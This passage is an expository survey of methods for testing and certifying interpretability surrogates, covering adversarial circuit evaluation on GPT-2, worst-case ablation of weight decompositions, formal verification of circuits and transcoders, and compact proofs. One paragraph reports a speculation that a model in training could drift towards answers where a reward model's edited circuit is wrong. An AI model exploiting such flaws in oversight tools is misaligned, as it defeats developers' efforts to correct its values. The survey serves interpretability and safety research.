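In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran an early test of this kind on three circuits that other researchers had published. Two are from GPT-2 small. The indirect-object circuit completes sentences such as "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the other person's name, and the greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, from a four-layer attention-only model, predicts which parameter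 of a Python function the documentation will describe next.

To run a circuit by itself, they replaced every signal from outside it with the signal that the same component produces on a second input. If the circuit fully accounts for the model's behavior on the task, the choice of second input shouldn't change the circuit's output. For each task they took 1,000 inputs and 1,000 second inputs, paired every input with every second input, and calculated the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's for each of the million pairs.

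They also ran a milder version, closer to how the circuits' discoverers had tested them, in which the second input differed only in the details the task depends on. For the indirect-object task, they changed the names but kept the same object and place.

| Circuit | Second input | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
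| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the full model is certain of a token, a KL divergence of 14.64 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about one in 2.3 million. This maximum came from pairing the sentence about Tiffany and Sean with outside signals from a sentence in which Daniel gives someone a drink. The full model's top choice was "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three were "them", "the" and "Daniel".

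With unrestricted pairs, the mean of 5.15 is already a sign that something is wrong. The matched pairs are a better example of a misleading average, because the indirect-object circuit's mean is only 0.59 but its maximum is 15 times as high.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst indirect-object sentences involved romantic objects. Six of the ten worst pairs were about a kiss or a necklace, two of the dataset's eight objects. When they grouped all the inputs by object, the circuit did especially badly on these two at the high percentiles. They suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but matter in romantic ones, though they didn't look for these components. The pattern isn't complete, since the other four pairs, including the very worst, were about a basketball. All four pairs with a kiss also used the same sentence.

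In seven of the ten worst pairs for the docstring circuit, the second input, which supplies the signals from outside the circuit, was the same function, one with a parameter called "file". In most of these seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", even though the function it was supposed to describe had no such parameter. Components outside the circuit must therefore strongly influence this task, at least for some inputs.

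The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases with unrestricted pairs, its most likely answer was the same as the full model's. The worst pairs combine a late year with an early one, which a simple calculation could have predicted. Only five two-digit endings give a year after 1694 in the same century, whereas 98 give a year after 1601. If the full model spread its probability evenly over the valid endings, and the outside signals moved the circuit all the way to the answer for 1601, the KL divergence for 1694 would be ln(98/5), or about 3. For 1650 it would be only ln(98/49), or about 0.7. The actual maximum of 5.31 is higher than this calculation allows, so the even spread can only be a rough approximation.

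### How many samples bound a percentile

The largest gap in a sample is a poor estimate of the largest gap overall, because a rarer and worse input may always be missing. High percentiles are easier to bound. Let *x*ₚ be the true *p*-th percentile of the gap. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sort *n* independent samples from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(*p* + ε)*n*⌉ as their upper bound, where ε is a safety margin. This fails only if at least that many samples fall below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability *p*, so the chance that the bound holds is

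$$\Pr(\hat x_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big),$$

where *F* is the cumulative binomial distribution, here the probability of at most that many successes in *n* trials.

In one row of their table, *p* = 0.99, ε = 0.005 and the confidence level is 95%. The exact calculation requires 1,049 samples. The bound is then the sixth-largest gap in the sample, and at most 1% of inputs should have a larger gap. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder formula, would require 59,915 samples.

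The formula doesn't apply directly to the million pairs, because each input appears in a thousand of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting the pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which they consider an underestimate. For the same *p* and ε, the formula then gives a confidence of 93%, so the 99th percentiles in the table above are fairly reliable.

### Removing parts of a model in the worst combination

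The search can also leave the input alone and vary what one does to the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does this for a method that splits a model's weights into simple parts. It writes each weight matrix *W* approximately as a sum,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

in which each part responds to one direction in the layer's input and writes along one direction in its output. The researchers split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model in this way and ended up with about 10,000 parts in use. A second network estimates how important each part is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average only 205 parts matter at any one position.

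If the other parts are unimportant, removing them shouldn't change the output. But removing them all at once is too weak a test, because their effects can cancel. Suppose one part raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant, although removing either one alone would change the prediction. A decomposition could also pass the test perfectly without revealing anything about how the model works, if it had a separate part for each training text that reproduced the model's output on that text.

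The paper therefore requires that one can remove the unimportant parts in any combination, wholly or partly. A part with importance *g* keeps a share

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

of its strength. If *g* is 1, the part stays whole whatever *r* is. If *g* is 0, *r* alone decides how much of it remains. A gradient search then adjusts the values of *r* to maximise the KL divergence between the outputs of the intact model and the altered one. The same search runs during training, so the parts and their importance scores have to adapt to it.

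This search changed only parts of the model that were supposed to be at least partly dispensable. After 20 steps, the KL divergence was 0.83, and the altered model could still write text that made some sense. The divergence rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most ln 50,277, or 10.8. By 160 steps, the altered model was much worse than that because it gave high probability to the wrong tokens.

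One likely reason is that the search used in training was weaker. It made only three adjustments for each training step, although it kept its values of *r* from one batch to the next. The paper calls even the search used for testing relatively primitive and suggests that much greater robustness is possible.

It also argues that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network may contain more small circuits than neurons, in which case the inactive ones add a little noise to every computation. This noise is harmless because it mostly cancels. If 10,000 inactive parts each push a token's score up or down by one unit at random, the total is typically around 100 units. If an adversary removes every part that pushes down, the total rises to about 5,000. The model would then fail, but a description that left out the inactive parts would still be good for nearly every purpose.

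The paper applies this argument to editing. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the parts that matter for biology, and that particular combination is very unlikely to also line up the noise on an unrelated text. If it did, the edited model would probably misbehave on that text and few others. The paper proposes judging robustness by the removals people will actually perform, but acknowledges that it has no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

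The argument about noise is sound in principle, but it doesn't explain the result at 160 steps well. The researchers required the search to use the same values of *r* for all 128 texts in a batch, which made it hard to exploit noise in individual texts. A combination that ruins the output across that many texts seems more likely to reflect a systematic flaw in the decomposition.

### Compressed and distilled copies

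Compressed models show roughly how much disagreement to expect even from a very close copy. Besides pruning, developers compress models by storing the weights less precisely, while trying to keep the behaviour the same. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 language models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies on ordinary texts, such as Wikipedia articles and maths problems. It counted flips, which are positions where the most likely next token changed.

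The flip rate, the share of top tokens that change, was close to the average total variation distance between the two models' predictions, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence was a less reliable guide. For small changes to a model, the flip rate grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, because the gap between the top two tokens shifts in proportion to the size of the change, while KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Halving the flip rate therefore takes about a fourfold reduction in KL divergence. The ratio of the flip rate to the square root of KL divergence also ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across combinations of model and text, so a KL divergence of 0.01 could mean that 1.3% of top tokens change, or 5.7%. A search that maximises KL divergence may therefore return different inputs from one that looks for changed top tokens.

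Overall accuracy can hide many of these changes. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study by Dutta and colleagues in which 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong after compression, although accuracy fell by less than 2%. In another study it cites, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias scores hardly changed. Answers that were uncertain before compression were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, so they may be a good place to start a search.

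*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained student networks to imitate a teacher, and their agreement with it on test data never reached 100%. An interpretable surrogate has the same task but must also be readable, which makes imitation harder, so it will almost certainly disagree with its network on some inputs. A search is most useful for finding where they disagree and how badly.

### Are worst-case inputs too unnatural to matter?

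A common objection to these searches is that they find inputs nobody would ever use. A surrogate that fails only on a meaningless string of characters may still be a good guide to everything the original does in practice.

The objection is right about some of the results, since nobody is likely to remove thousands of parts of a model in the exact combination that a 160-step search selects. It also partly applies to the circuit tests. The sentences were ordinary, but the signals from outside the circuit came from a different sentence, which put the model in a state that no single text would produce. Matching the second sentence more closely to the first cut the indirect-object circuit's mean KL divergence from 5.15 to 0.59, so most of the average gap depended on the mismatch.

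The worst cases remained, however. In one sentence from the matched pairs, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital and Steven gives a kiss to someone. The full model's top answer was "Alicia", while the circuit's was "Steven". The sentence is ordinary, and the other sentence in the pair had the same hospital and kiss. Compressed models can also diverge on ordinary inputs. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats and got different outputs on standard maths and programming problems. In a more precise 32-bit format, the outputs always agreed.

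Researchers can also keep the inputs natural by limiting *S* to paraphrases of real prompts or to text to which a language model assigns high probability. This makes each disagreement more relevant but leaves out inputs that someone might construct on purpose.

Whether that is acceptable depends on where later inputs will come from. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Developers might edit the reward model to bring it closer to human values, using a circuit to decide what to change. The model in training is rewarded for high scores, so it may drift towards answers for which the circuit was wrong and the edit fails. They acknowledge that this is speculation, but if it happened, training would in effect search for the surrogate's mistakes, whether or not the inputs were natural.

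## Can agreement be proved for every input in a region?

Ruling out disagreements requires a certificate, a proof that covers every input in a region at once. Even a thorough search can't rule them out. For a surrogate, the certificate must prove worst-case fidelity, meaning that the gap between the surrogate and the network is at most δ everywhere in *S*. Verification programs can now prove such statements for small image classifiers and for single layers of language models.

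### Bounding a network's output

A continuous region contains infinitely many points, so nobody can test them all. A verification program instead computes, layer by layer, a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from inputs in the region. If that set contains no forbidden output, the network can't produce one anywhere in the region.

The simplest way to bound outputs over a region is to track a lowest and a highest value for each number computed. A ReLU unit returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so if *x* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. These intervals take little compute, but they don't record which quantities depend on the same input. For *x* − *x*, the method subtracts one interval from the other and returns −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0.

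A better method keeps the dependence on *x* and puts only the remaining uncertainty into an interval. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) − *x*/2 equals |*x*|/2, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \in \tfrac{x}{2} + \left[0, \tfrac12\right].$$

The ReLU curve lies between two parallel lines. Linear layers can then add and subtract the *x*/2 terms exactly, and only the intervals accumulate.

If the bound is too loose, the program can split the region and treat each piece separately. Once each ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, so enough splitting gives an exact answer. But *n* units can require up to 2ⁿ cases, and the problem is NP-hard in general. Most programs therefore run under a time limit and end with a proof, a counterexample or neither. Running out of time doesn't show that the property is false.

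### Running the two models side by side

One way to certify a surrogate is to bound each model's output separately and subtract the ranges. Suppose the original is *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*), the surrogate is the straight line *g*(*x*) = *x*/2 + 1/4, and *x* again lies between −1 and 1. Then *f* is between 0 and 1, and *g* is between −1/4 and 3/4, so *f* − *g* is between −3/4 and 5/4.

This is much too pessimistic, because it allows *f* to take its value at one input and *g* at another. The remedy is to join the two models into one network with a shared input, whose output is *f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*), and to bound that:

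$$f(x) - g(x) \in \tfrac{x}{2} + \left[0,\tfrac12\right] - \tfrac{x}{2} - \tfrac14 = \left[-\tfrac14, \tfrac14\right].$$

The *x*/2 terms cancel, and the bound is exact. The gap is 1/4 at both ends of the region and −1/4 in the middle, and no other straight line has a smaller maximum absolute gap.

With two ReLU units the bound can be loose even for a perfect surrogate. Let *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), which equals *x* for every input, and let *g*(*x*) = *x*. The second unit lies in −*x*/2 + [0, 1/2], so the program encloses *f* in *x* + [−1/2, 1/2] and certifies only that the two models differ by at most 1/2. If it splits the region at zero, one unit is off and the other is linear in each half, and the computed difference is exactly 0. A large certified bound may reflect a poor surrogate, a loose proof or both. Searching for inputs where the models disagree helps to tell these apart,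 since the largest gap found is a lower bound on the true maximum.

Researchers first developed this technique to compare two versions of one network. *ReluDiff* (2020) points out that tools built for a single network can't exploit the similarity between two. *NeuroDiff* (2020) takes two networks, a box of inputs and a tolerance, and bounds the difference between corresponding neurons at every layer. This works well for near-copies because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. If the inputs to two corresponding neurons differ by at most 0.1, so do their outputs. For classifiers, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) also checks top-1 equivalence, which means that both networks assign the same class to each input in the region. A transcoder has no neurons that correspond to those of the MLP it imitates, so the cancellation has to happen in the output, as in the straight-line example.

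### Certified circuits in image classifiers

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply side-by-side verification to circuits. They duplicate the network, hold everything outside the circuit fixed in the copy, and connect the copy to the intact original. They define two properties that a circuit *C* of a network *f* can have.

An input-robust circuit stays close to the network when the input changes. With the activations outside the circuit fixed at constant values α, such as zero, it must satisfy

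$$\|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z},$$

where 𝒵 consists of small neighbourhoods around a set of chosen images.

A patching-robust circuit stays close to the network when the signals from outside the circuit change. The image *x* is now fixed, and α ranges over all the activations that the rest of the network could produce on an input in 𝒵:

$$\|f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every reachable } \alpha.$$

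This is a continuous version of the test by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who took the outside signals from a thousand other sentences.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through its components one by one, deleting each one whose removal keeps the circuit within the tolerance δ. They usually check this on sampled inputs, while in the certified version they delete a component only if a verification program proves that the property still holds. They compared the two versions on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the rest. The table gives their results for input robustness, averaged over about 100 circuits per dataset.

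| Dataset | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust because they were built to be. Most circuits found by sampling, however, failed somewhere in the neighbourhoods of the images used to find them. Repairing them took about one to three extra components on average. For TaxiNet, the sampled circuit an auditor would read typically lacks one filter out of seven.

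The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the ordinary circuits were robust, depending on the dataset and on whether Hadad and colleagues replaced the outside signals with zeros or averages. Certified circuits were about the same size as the ordinary ones, and slightly smaller for MNIST.

The main obstacle is computing time. Finding a certified circuit for CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes for input robustness and 90 minutes for patching robustness, on networks small enough to serve as benchmarks in verification competitions. Each attempted deletion requires a new proof, so the number of proofs grows with the number of components, and each proof becomes harder as the network grows.

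### Paraphrases and the features of language models

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applied certificates to the sparse autoencoders and transcoders of language models. It first tested whether the most active features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, using GPT-2 and four newer small models: Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B.

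They took sentences from Wikipedia and, in each one, chose a target word that has many meanings. A minor paraphrase replaced one word before the target with a synonym from the dictionary WordNet, a medium one replaced all the content words before the target, and for a major one a language model rewrote the sentence. They recorded the activations at the target word for all the paraphrases and computed the smallest box that contained them. They then used a gradient search to look for the point in the box where the 20 most active features differed most from those for the original sentence.

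The Jaccard index measures the overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of 20 share *m* features, the index is *m*/(40 − *m*). Averaged over layers, it fell to between 0.37 and 0.79 for minor paraphrases, or about 11 to 18 shared features, depending on the model and the type of surrogate. For major paraphrases it fell to between 0.13 and 0.54, or about 5 to 14 shared features. The overlap was lowest for the GPT-2 autoencoder, where only about two of the 20 features in the worst layer remained after a major paraphrase.

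These figures describe the worst point found in a box, and there may be no real sentence that produces it. The paper's leading example has the same limitation. For a request about how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment, four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. At one point in the box all four dropped out, so an auditor who relied on features would lose this warning there. The box came from harmless changes such as "someone" to "somebody", but Ladner and Althoff found the point by running 300 steps of gradient search inside it. The example therefore shows that the features are fragile near real activations, but not that swapping "someone" for "somebody" would deceive the auditor.

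### δ-equivalence

Stable features aren't enough to make a surrogate faithful. An autoencoder that activated the same harmless features on every input would have a perfect Jaccard index. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the difference between the surrogate and the part of the model it stands for. They call a surrogate at layer *k* δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations 𝓗 if, for every *h* in 𝓗,

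$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{or} \quad \|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta,$$

where the first condition is for sparse autoencoders and the second for transcoders. The norm is the largest error in any single coordinate, so δ limits the error in all of them.

The proof follows the straight-line example in many dimensions. The program encloses the MLP in a linear function of *h* plus an interval, does the same for the transcoder, and subtracts:

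$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \in (M_{\mathrm{MLP}} - M_{\mathrm{TC}})\,h + (I_{\mathrm{MLP}} - I_{\mathrm{TC}}).$$

The more alike the two matrices *M* are, the more of the dependence on *h* cancels. A transcoder has only one non-linear layer, so the program can compute the matrix for the whole transcoder without tracking a separate error term for each feature. For GPT-2, with 24,576 features and 768 coordinates, this reduces the transcoder's computation by a factor of about 32. Running the program on one sentence and one layer took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

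For each sentence and layer, Ladner and Althoff searched for the smallest δ they could certify and used a gradient search to find the largest error they could demonstrate. The true maximum error lies between the two. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified bound for the autoencoder was typically below 1, about as much as the model's own activations varied across the same inputs. In layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 for minor paraphrases, and 0.19 and 1.9 for major ones. The wider box for major paraphrases raised both bounds and widened the gap between them.

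In all the models, the gap grew in later layers. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the surrogates there may be too inaccurate to support meaningful interpretations. They also note that the errors found by search grew too, so loose proofs can't fully explain the growth. However, δ is an absolute error, not divided by the size of the signal as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is. If activations are larger in later layers, δ will grow even if the relative error stays the same.

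### Training surrogates to be verifiable

Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with an added penalty on the size of the set of all possible errors within each box. This reduced the certified bound by about 90%. It did not make the autoencoder harder to read, since the average number of active features on ordinary inputs fell from 74 to 14. Its reconstruction of ordinary inputs got slightly worse.

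The bound was still large after this training reduced it by 90%. The median certified error was about 50, while the boxes typically extended only about 0.7 from the centre. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound was above 870.

Another experiment used boxes of the same size for every sentence, with a separate autoencoder trained for each size tested. The table shows the median certified error.

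| Distance from centre to edge of box | Standard autoencoder | Trained for verification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

The new training almost tripled the certified error for the smallest box and reduced it only for larger boxes, where the bounds were already poor. For the standard autoencoder, making the box 50 times as wide raised the certified error more than 4,000-fold, so a good certificate for a tiny region gives little idea of what could be proved for a region large enough to be useful.

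The training helped even less with the list of active features. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value in the box. Even after training, only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 features passed this test, though more may stay in the top 20.

Not all of the changes are errors in the surrogate. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and if the model computes something different after a change of wording, a faithful surrogate should show different features. Ladner and Althoff therefore attribute the low number partly to the model. But a prediction may also change just because two tokens were nearly tied, so the 21% doesn't measure how much of the change in features was justified.

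### From one layer to a whole model

Each of these certificates covers only one layer. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff built the box from activations recorded there. They didn't prove that every paraphrase in the first layer's box leads to an activation in the next layer's box. Passing the original region through the attention layers and MLPs would give such a proof, but the enclosures quickly become too large to be useful.

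One proposal is to verify each block of the model separately, then check that every possible output of one block lies inside the box assumed for the next. If this held for every block, the separate certificates would combine into one for the whole model, but so far it doesn't. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the box would have to be about five times as large, and a larger box raises the certified error. Retraining the language model to be more robust would help, but the certificate would then be for a different model.

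Even a complete chain of this kind would bound each surrogate's error only on the original model's activations. Certifying a replacement model that runs on its own would also require bounding how much errors build up from layer to layer.

### Surrogates that match exactly

The strictest requirement is δ = 0 on the whole domain. Most readable surrogates can't meet it, just as no straight line can equal a ReLU on both sides of zero. But exact surrogates exist for some models, especially tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees.

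*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) finds the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as an ensemble on every possible input. This is possible because each tree in the ensemble compares features with fixed thresholds, which divide the input space into a finite grid of boxes. The ensemble gives the same answer everywhere within a box. The algorithm finds the smallest tree for small groups of boxes and combines these into trees for larger groups.

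The number of boxes grows quickly, and ten features with nine thresholds each already give 10¹⁰. The problem is NP-hard. Vidal and Ferry explain that even checking whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, although comparing two single trees is easy. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that an exact tree can grow too large to interpret, and that many of its regions contribute nothing to classifying real samples.

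An alternative is to keep the ensemble but use fewer trees. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that reweights the trees, setting as many weights as possible to zero while ensuring that the smaller ensemble always gives the same answer as the original. Like the method Weiss and colleagues used to extract automata, it refits to each counterexample, but here an optimisation program searches the entire input space, so when the program finds no more counterexamples, none exist.

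ReLU networks can also be simplified exactly, though to a more limited extent. If a program proves that a unit is off for every input in a region, deleting that unit changes no output there. If the unit is always on in the region, it can be merged into the next linear layer. The smaller network matches the original exactly in that region, but it may be hardly more readable.

### Compact proofs

Certificates can also test an explanation of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn such an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running a small network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but the proof is long. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it identifies groups of inputs that the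 network treats alike and parts of the network that hardly affect its output.

They trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLPs, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the number they attend to most. To turn this into a proof, the researchers set everything the explanation leaves out to whatever values would hurt the network most. This is ablation with the worst possible replacement instead of zero or an average. They compared 102 ways of doing it, including these:

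| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with two matrices simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof uses the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full input. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation and lower the guaranteed accuracy much further.

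The main difficulty is that small errors compound. The matrix that determines attention has one component about 620 times as large as the next, so keeping only that component causes little error. But this matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In the real network these errors mostly don't accumulate, but there may be no short explanation for this. The researchers suggest that future work might have to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

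Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP. Their transformers add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but had checked the step between them only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral,

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

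where *a* and *b* are the inputs, *c* is a possible answer and *k* is one of a few frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, so the surrogate for the MLP is the integral itself, and the error is the usual error of approximating an area by rectangles. Yip and colleagues could bound it from the positions and widths of the rectangles, in time proportional to the number of parameters, without running the MLP on every pair of numbers.

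The link between surrogates and compact proofs is clearest in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024). The networks in this paper combine two reorderings of five objects into one, and since there are 120 reorderings, there are 14,400 possible inputs. The researchers used their explanation of each network to build an idealised version of it. They calculated the idealised version's margin, which is how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other, and then bounded how much the original's margin could differ. Wherever the idealised version's margin is larger than that bound, the original must be right too. A bound on the difference between a surrogate and its network can support a safety conclusion in the same way.

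The idealised network is so symmetrical that one run gives its preference for all 14,400 inputs. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. Many of the networks where it failed turned out not to fit the explanation, and some lacked parts that the explanation required. An older explanation of the same networks gave a guarantee of 0% in every case, although its observations about individual neurons were correct.

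Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one is only weak evidence against it, because the person writing the proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. A guarantee of accuracy also doesn't fully establish the mechanism. The trivial proof, which runs the network on every input, gives the tightest bound of all, so a tight bound supports an explanation only if the proof is also short.

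These proofs are far from feasible for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token inputs, and even the method that only checks combinations of three would have over 10¹⁴ of them. Such proofs also need a precise definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most tasks people give a language model.

### Who chooses the region?

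A certificate proves that a surrogate is close to the original on *S*, but it gives no evidence that *S* was a good choice. Hadad and colleagues use small neighbourhoods of particular images. A new photograph of the same traffic sign from another angle would almost certainly lie outside them. The boxes for language models contain every paraphrase used to build them, but a new paraphrase may fall outside. A GPT-2 activation has 768 coordinates, and if each independently had a 99.9% chance of staying within its limits, the whole activation would stay inside the box only 46% of the time. The boxes also contain points that no sentence produces, and the certified bound has to cover these too.

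Some certificates cover changes to something besides the input. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit-finding method will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to its dataset. This makes the circuit less dependent on an arbitrary choice of examples, but the method could still consistently return an unfaithful circuit.

Choosing the region from data makes it more relevant. Vidal and Ferry describe recent work that requires a reduced tree ensemble to match the original only on plausible inputs, where a score for plausibility is set so that the region covers a chosen share of the data. This permits smaller surrogates, but it brings back the problem of distribution shift. If later inputs come from a distribution *Q*, the certificate implies only that

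$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}[d(x) > \delta] \le \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \notin S].$$

A proof of agreement over a region *S* holds however common each input in *S* becomes, which is an advantage over a sampled agreement rate. But if 2% of next year's loan applicants fall outside *S*, the surrogate could disagree with the network on all of them. The bank can check whether each applicant is inside *S* when the application arrives, and decline to rely on the surrogate if not, although it can't prove in advance how often applicants will fall outside.

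## Can a surrogate give the right answers by a different mechanism?

A certificate can prove that a surrogate and its network give the same outputs throughout a region, but it doesn't show that they compute those outputs in the same way. Selection sort and insertion sort, for example, return the same result for every list but reach it through different steps. Given the list 3, 2, 1, selection sort first swaps the smallest number with the one at the front, which gives 1, 2, 3. Insertion sort first moves the 2 in front of the 3, which gives 2, 3, 1, and then moves the 1 to the front.

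Insertion sort therefore has perfect behavioural agreement with selection sort but isn't mechanistically faithful to it, because it doesn't go through the same steps.

Researchers define "the same steps" in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues ask whether disturbing the surrogate has the same effects as disturbing the original. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* requires that the parts it marks as important be enough to produce the output, no matter which of the other parts are removed. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, call a circuit faithful if the features it presents as causes match the intermediate computations that ablating the original would reveal. All three definitions require more than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs.

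The problem became more serious when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. If a sparse autoencoder's features are readable and add up to the activations, it gives a valid description of those activations, even if not a useful one. A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output well while getting the layer's computation wrong. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah writes that he didn't fully appreciate at the time how radical this change was.

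### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example in which the right mechanism is known. The note is informal, and he asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two ReLU units per number:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

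If a number is −0.4, the first unit returns 0 and the second returns 0.4. In the basic training data, each number is either zero or drawn at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same units as the original.

Olah then repeated one input many times, the point *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds the following to the output:

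$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The product *p* · *x* is the sum of the first three numbers, so it equals 3 at *p*. If λ = 1 and *b* = 2, the feature's activation there is 1 and it writes *p*, which is the correct answer. On most other inputs the sum is below 2 and the feature is off. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original doesn't treat *p* specially, so the transcoder has memorised something the original hasn't.

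The ordinary units already give the right answer at *p*, but they need three active features to do so, while the datapoint feature needs only one. The advantage of memorising *p* is therefore a lower sparsity penalty, not better reconstruction. The penalty applies every time *p* appears, so this advantage grows when *p* is more frequent or the penalty is heavier. Olah varied both and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed. The transcoder also kept features for the first three numbers, but rotated them so that they no longer activated on *p*.

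A datapoint feature would be correct if the original model had also memorised *p*, and language models very likely do memorise some of their training data. But the feature looks the same whether or not the original memorised *p*, so one can't tell which is true from the transcoder alone.

The mistake shows up on inputs close to *p*. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the original returns 0.9, 1, 1 for the first three numbers. The datapoint feature's activation also falls to 0.9, and because that feature writes to all three outputs, the surrogate returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.9.

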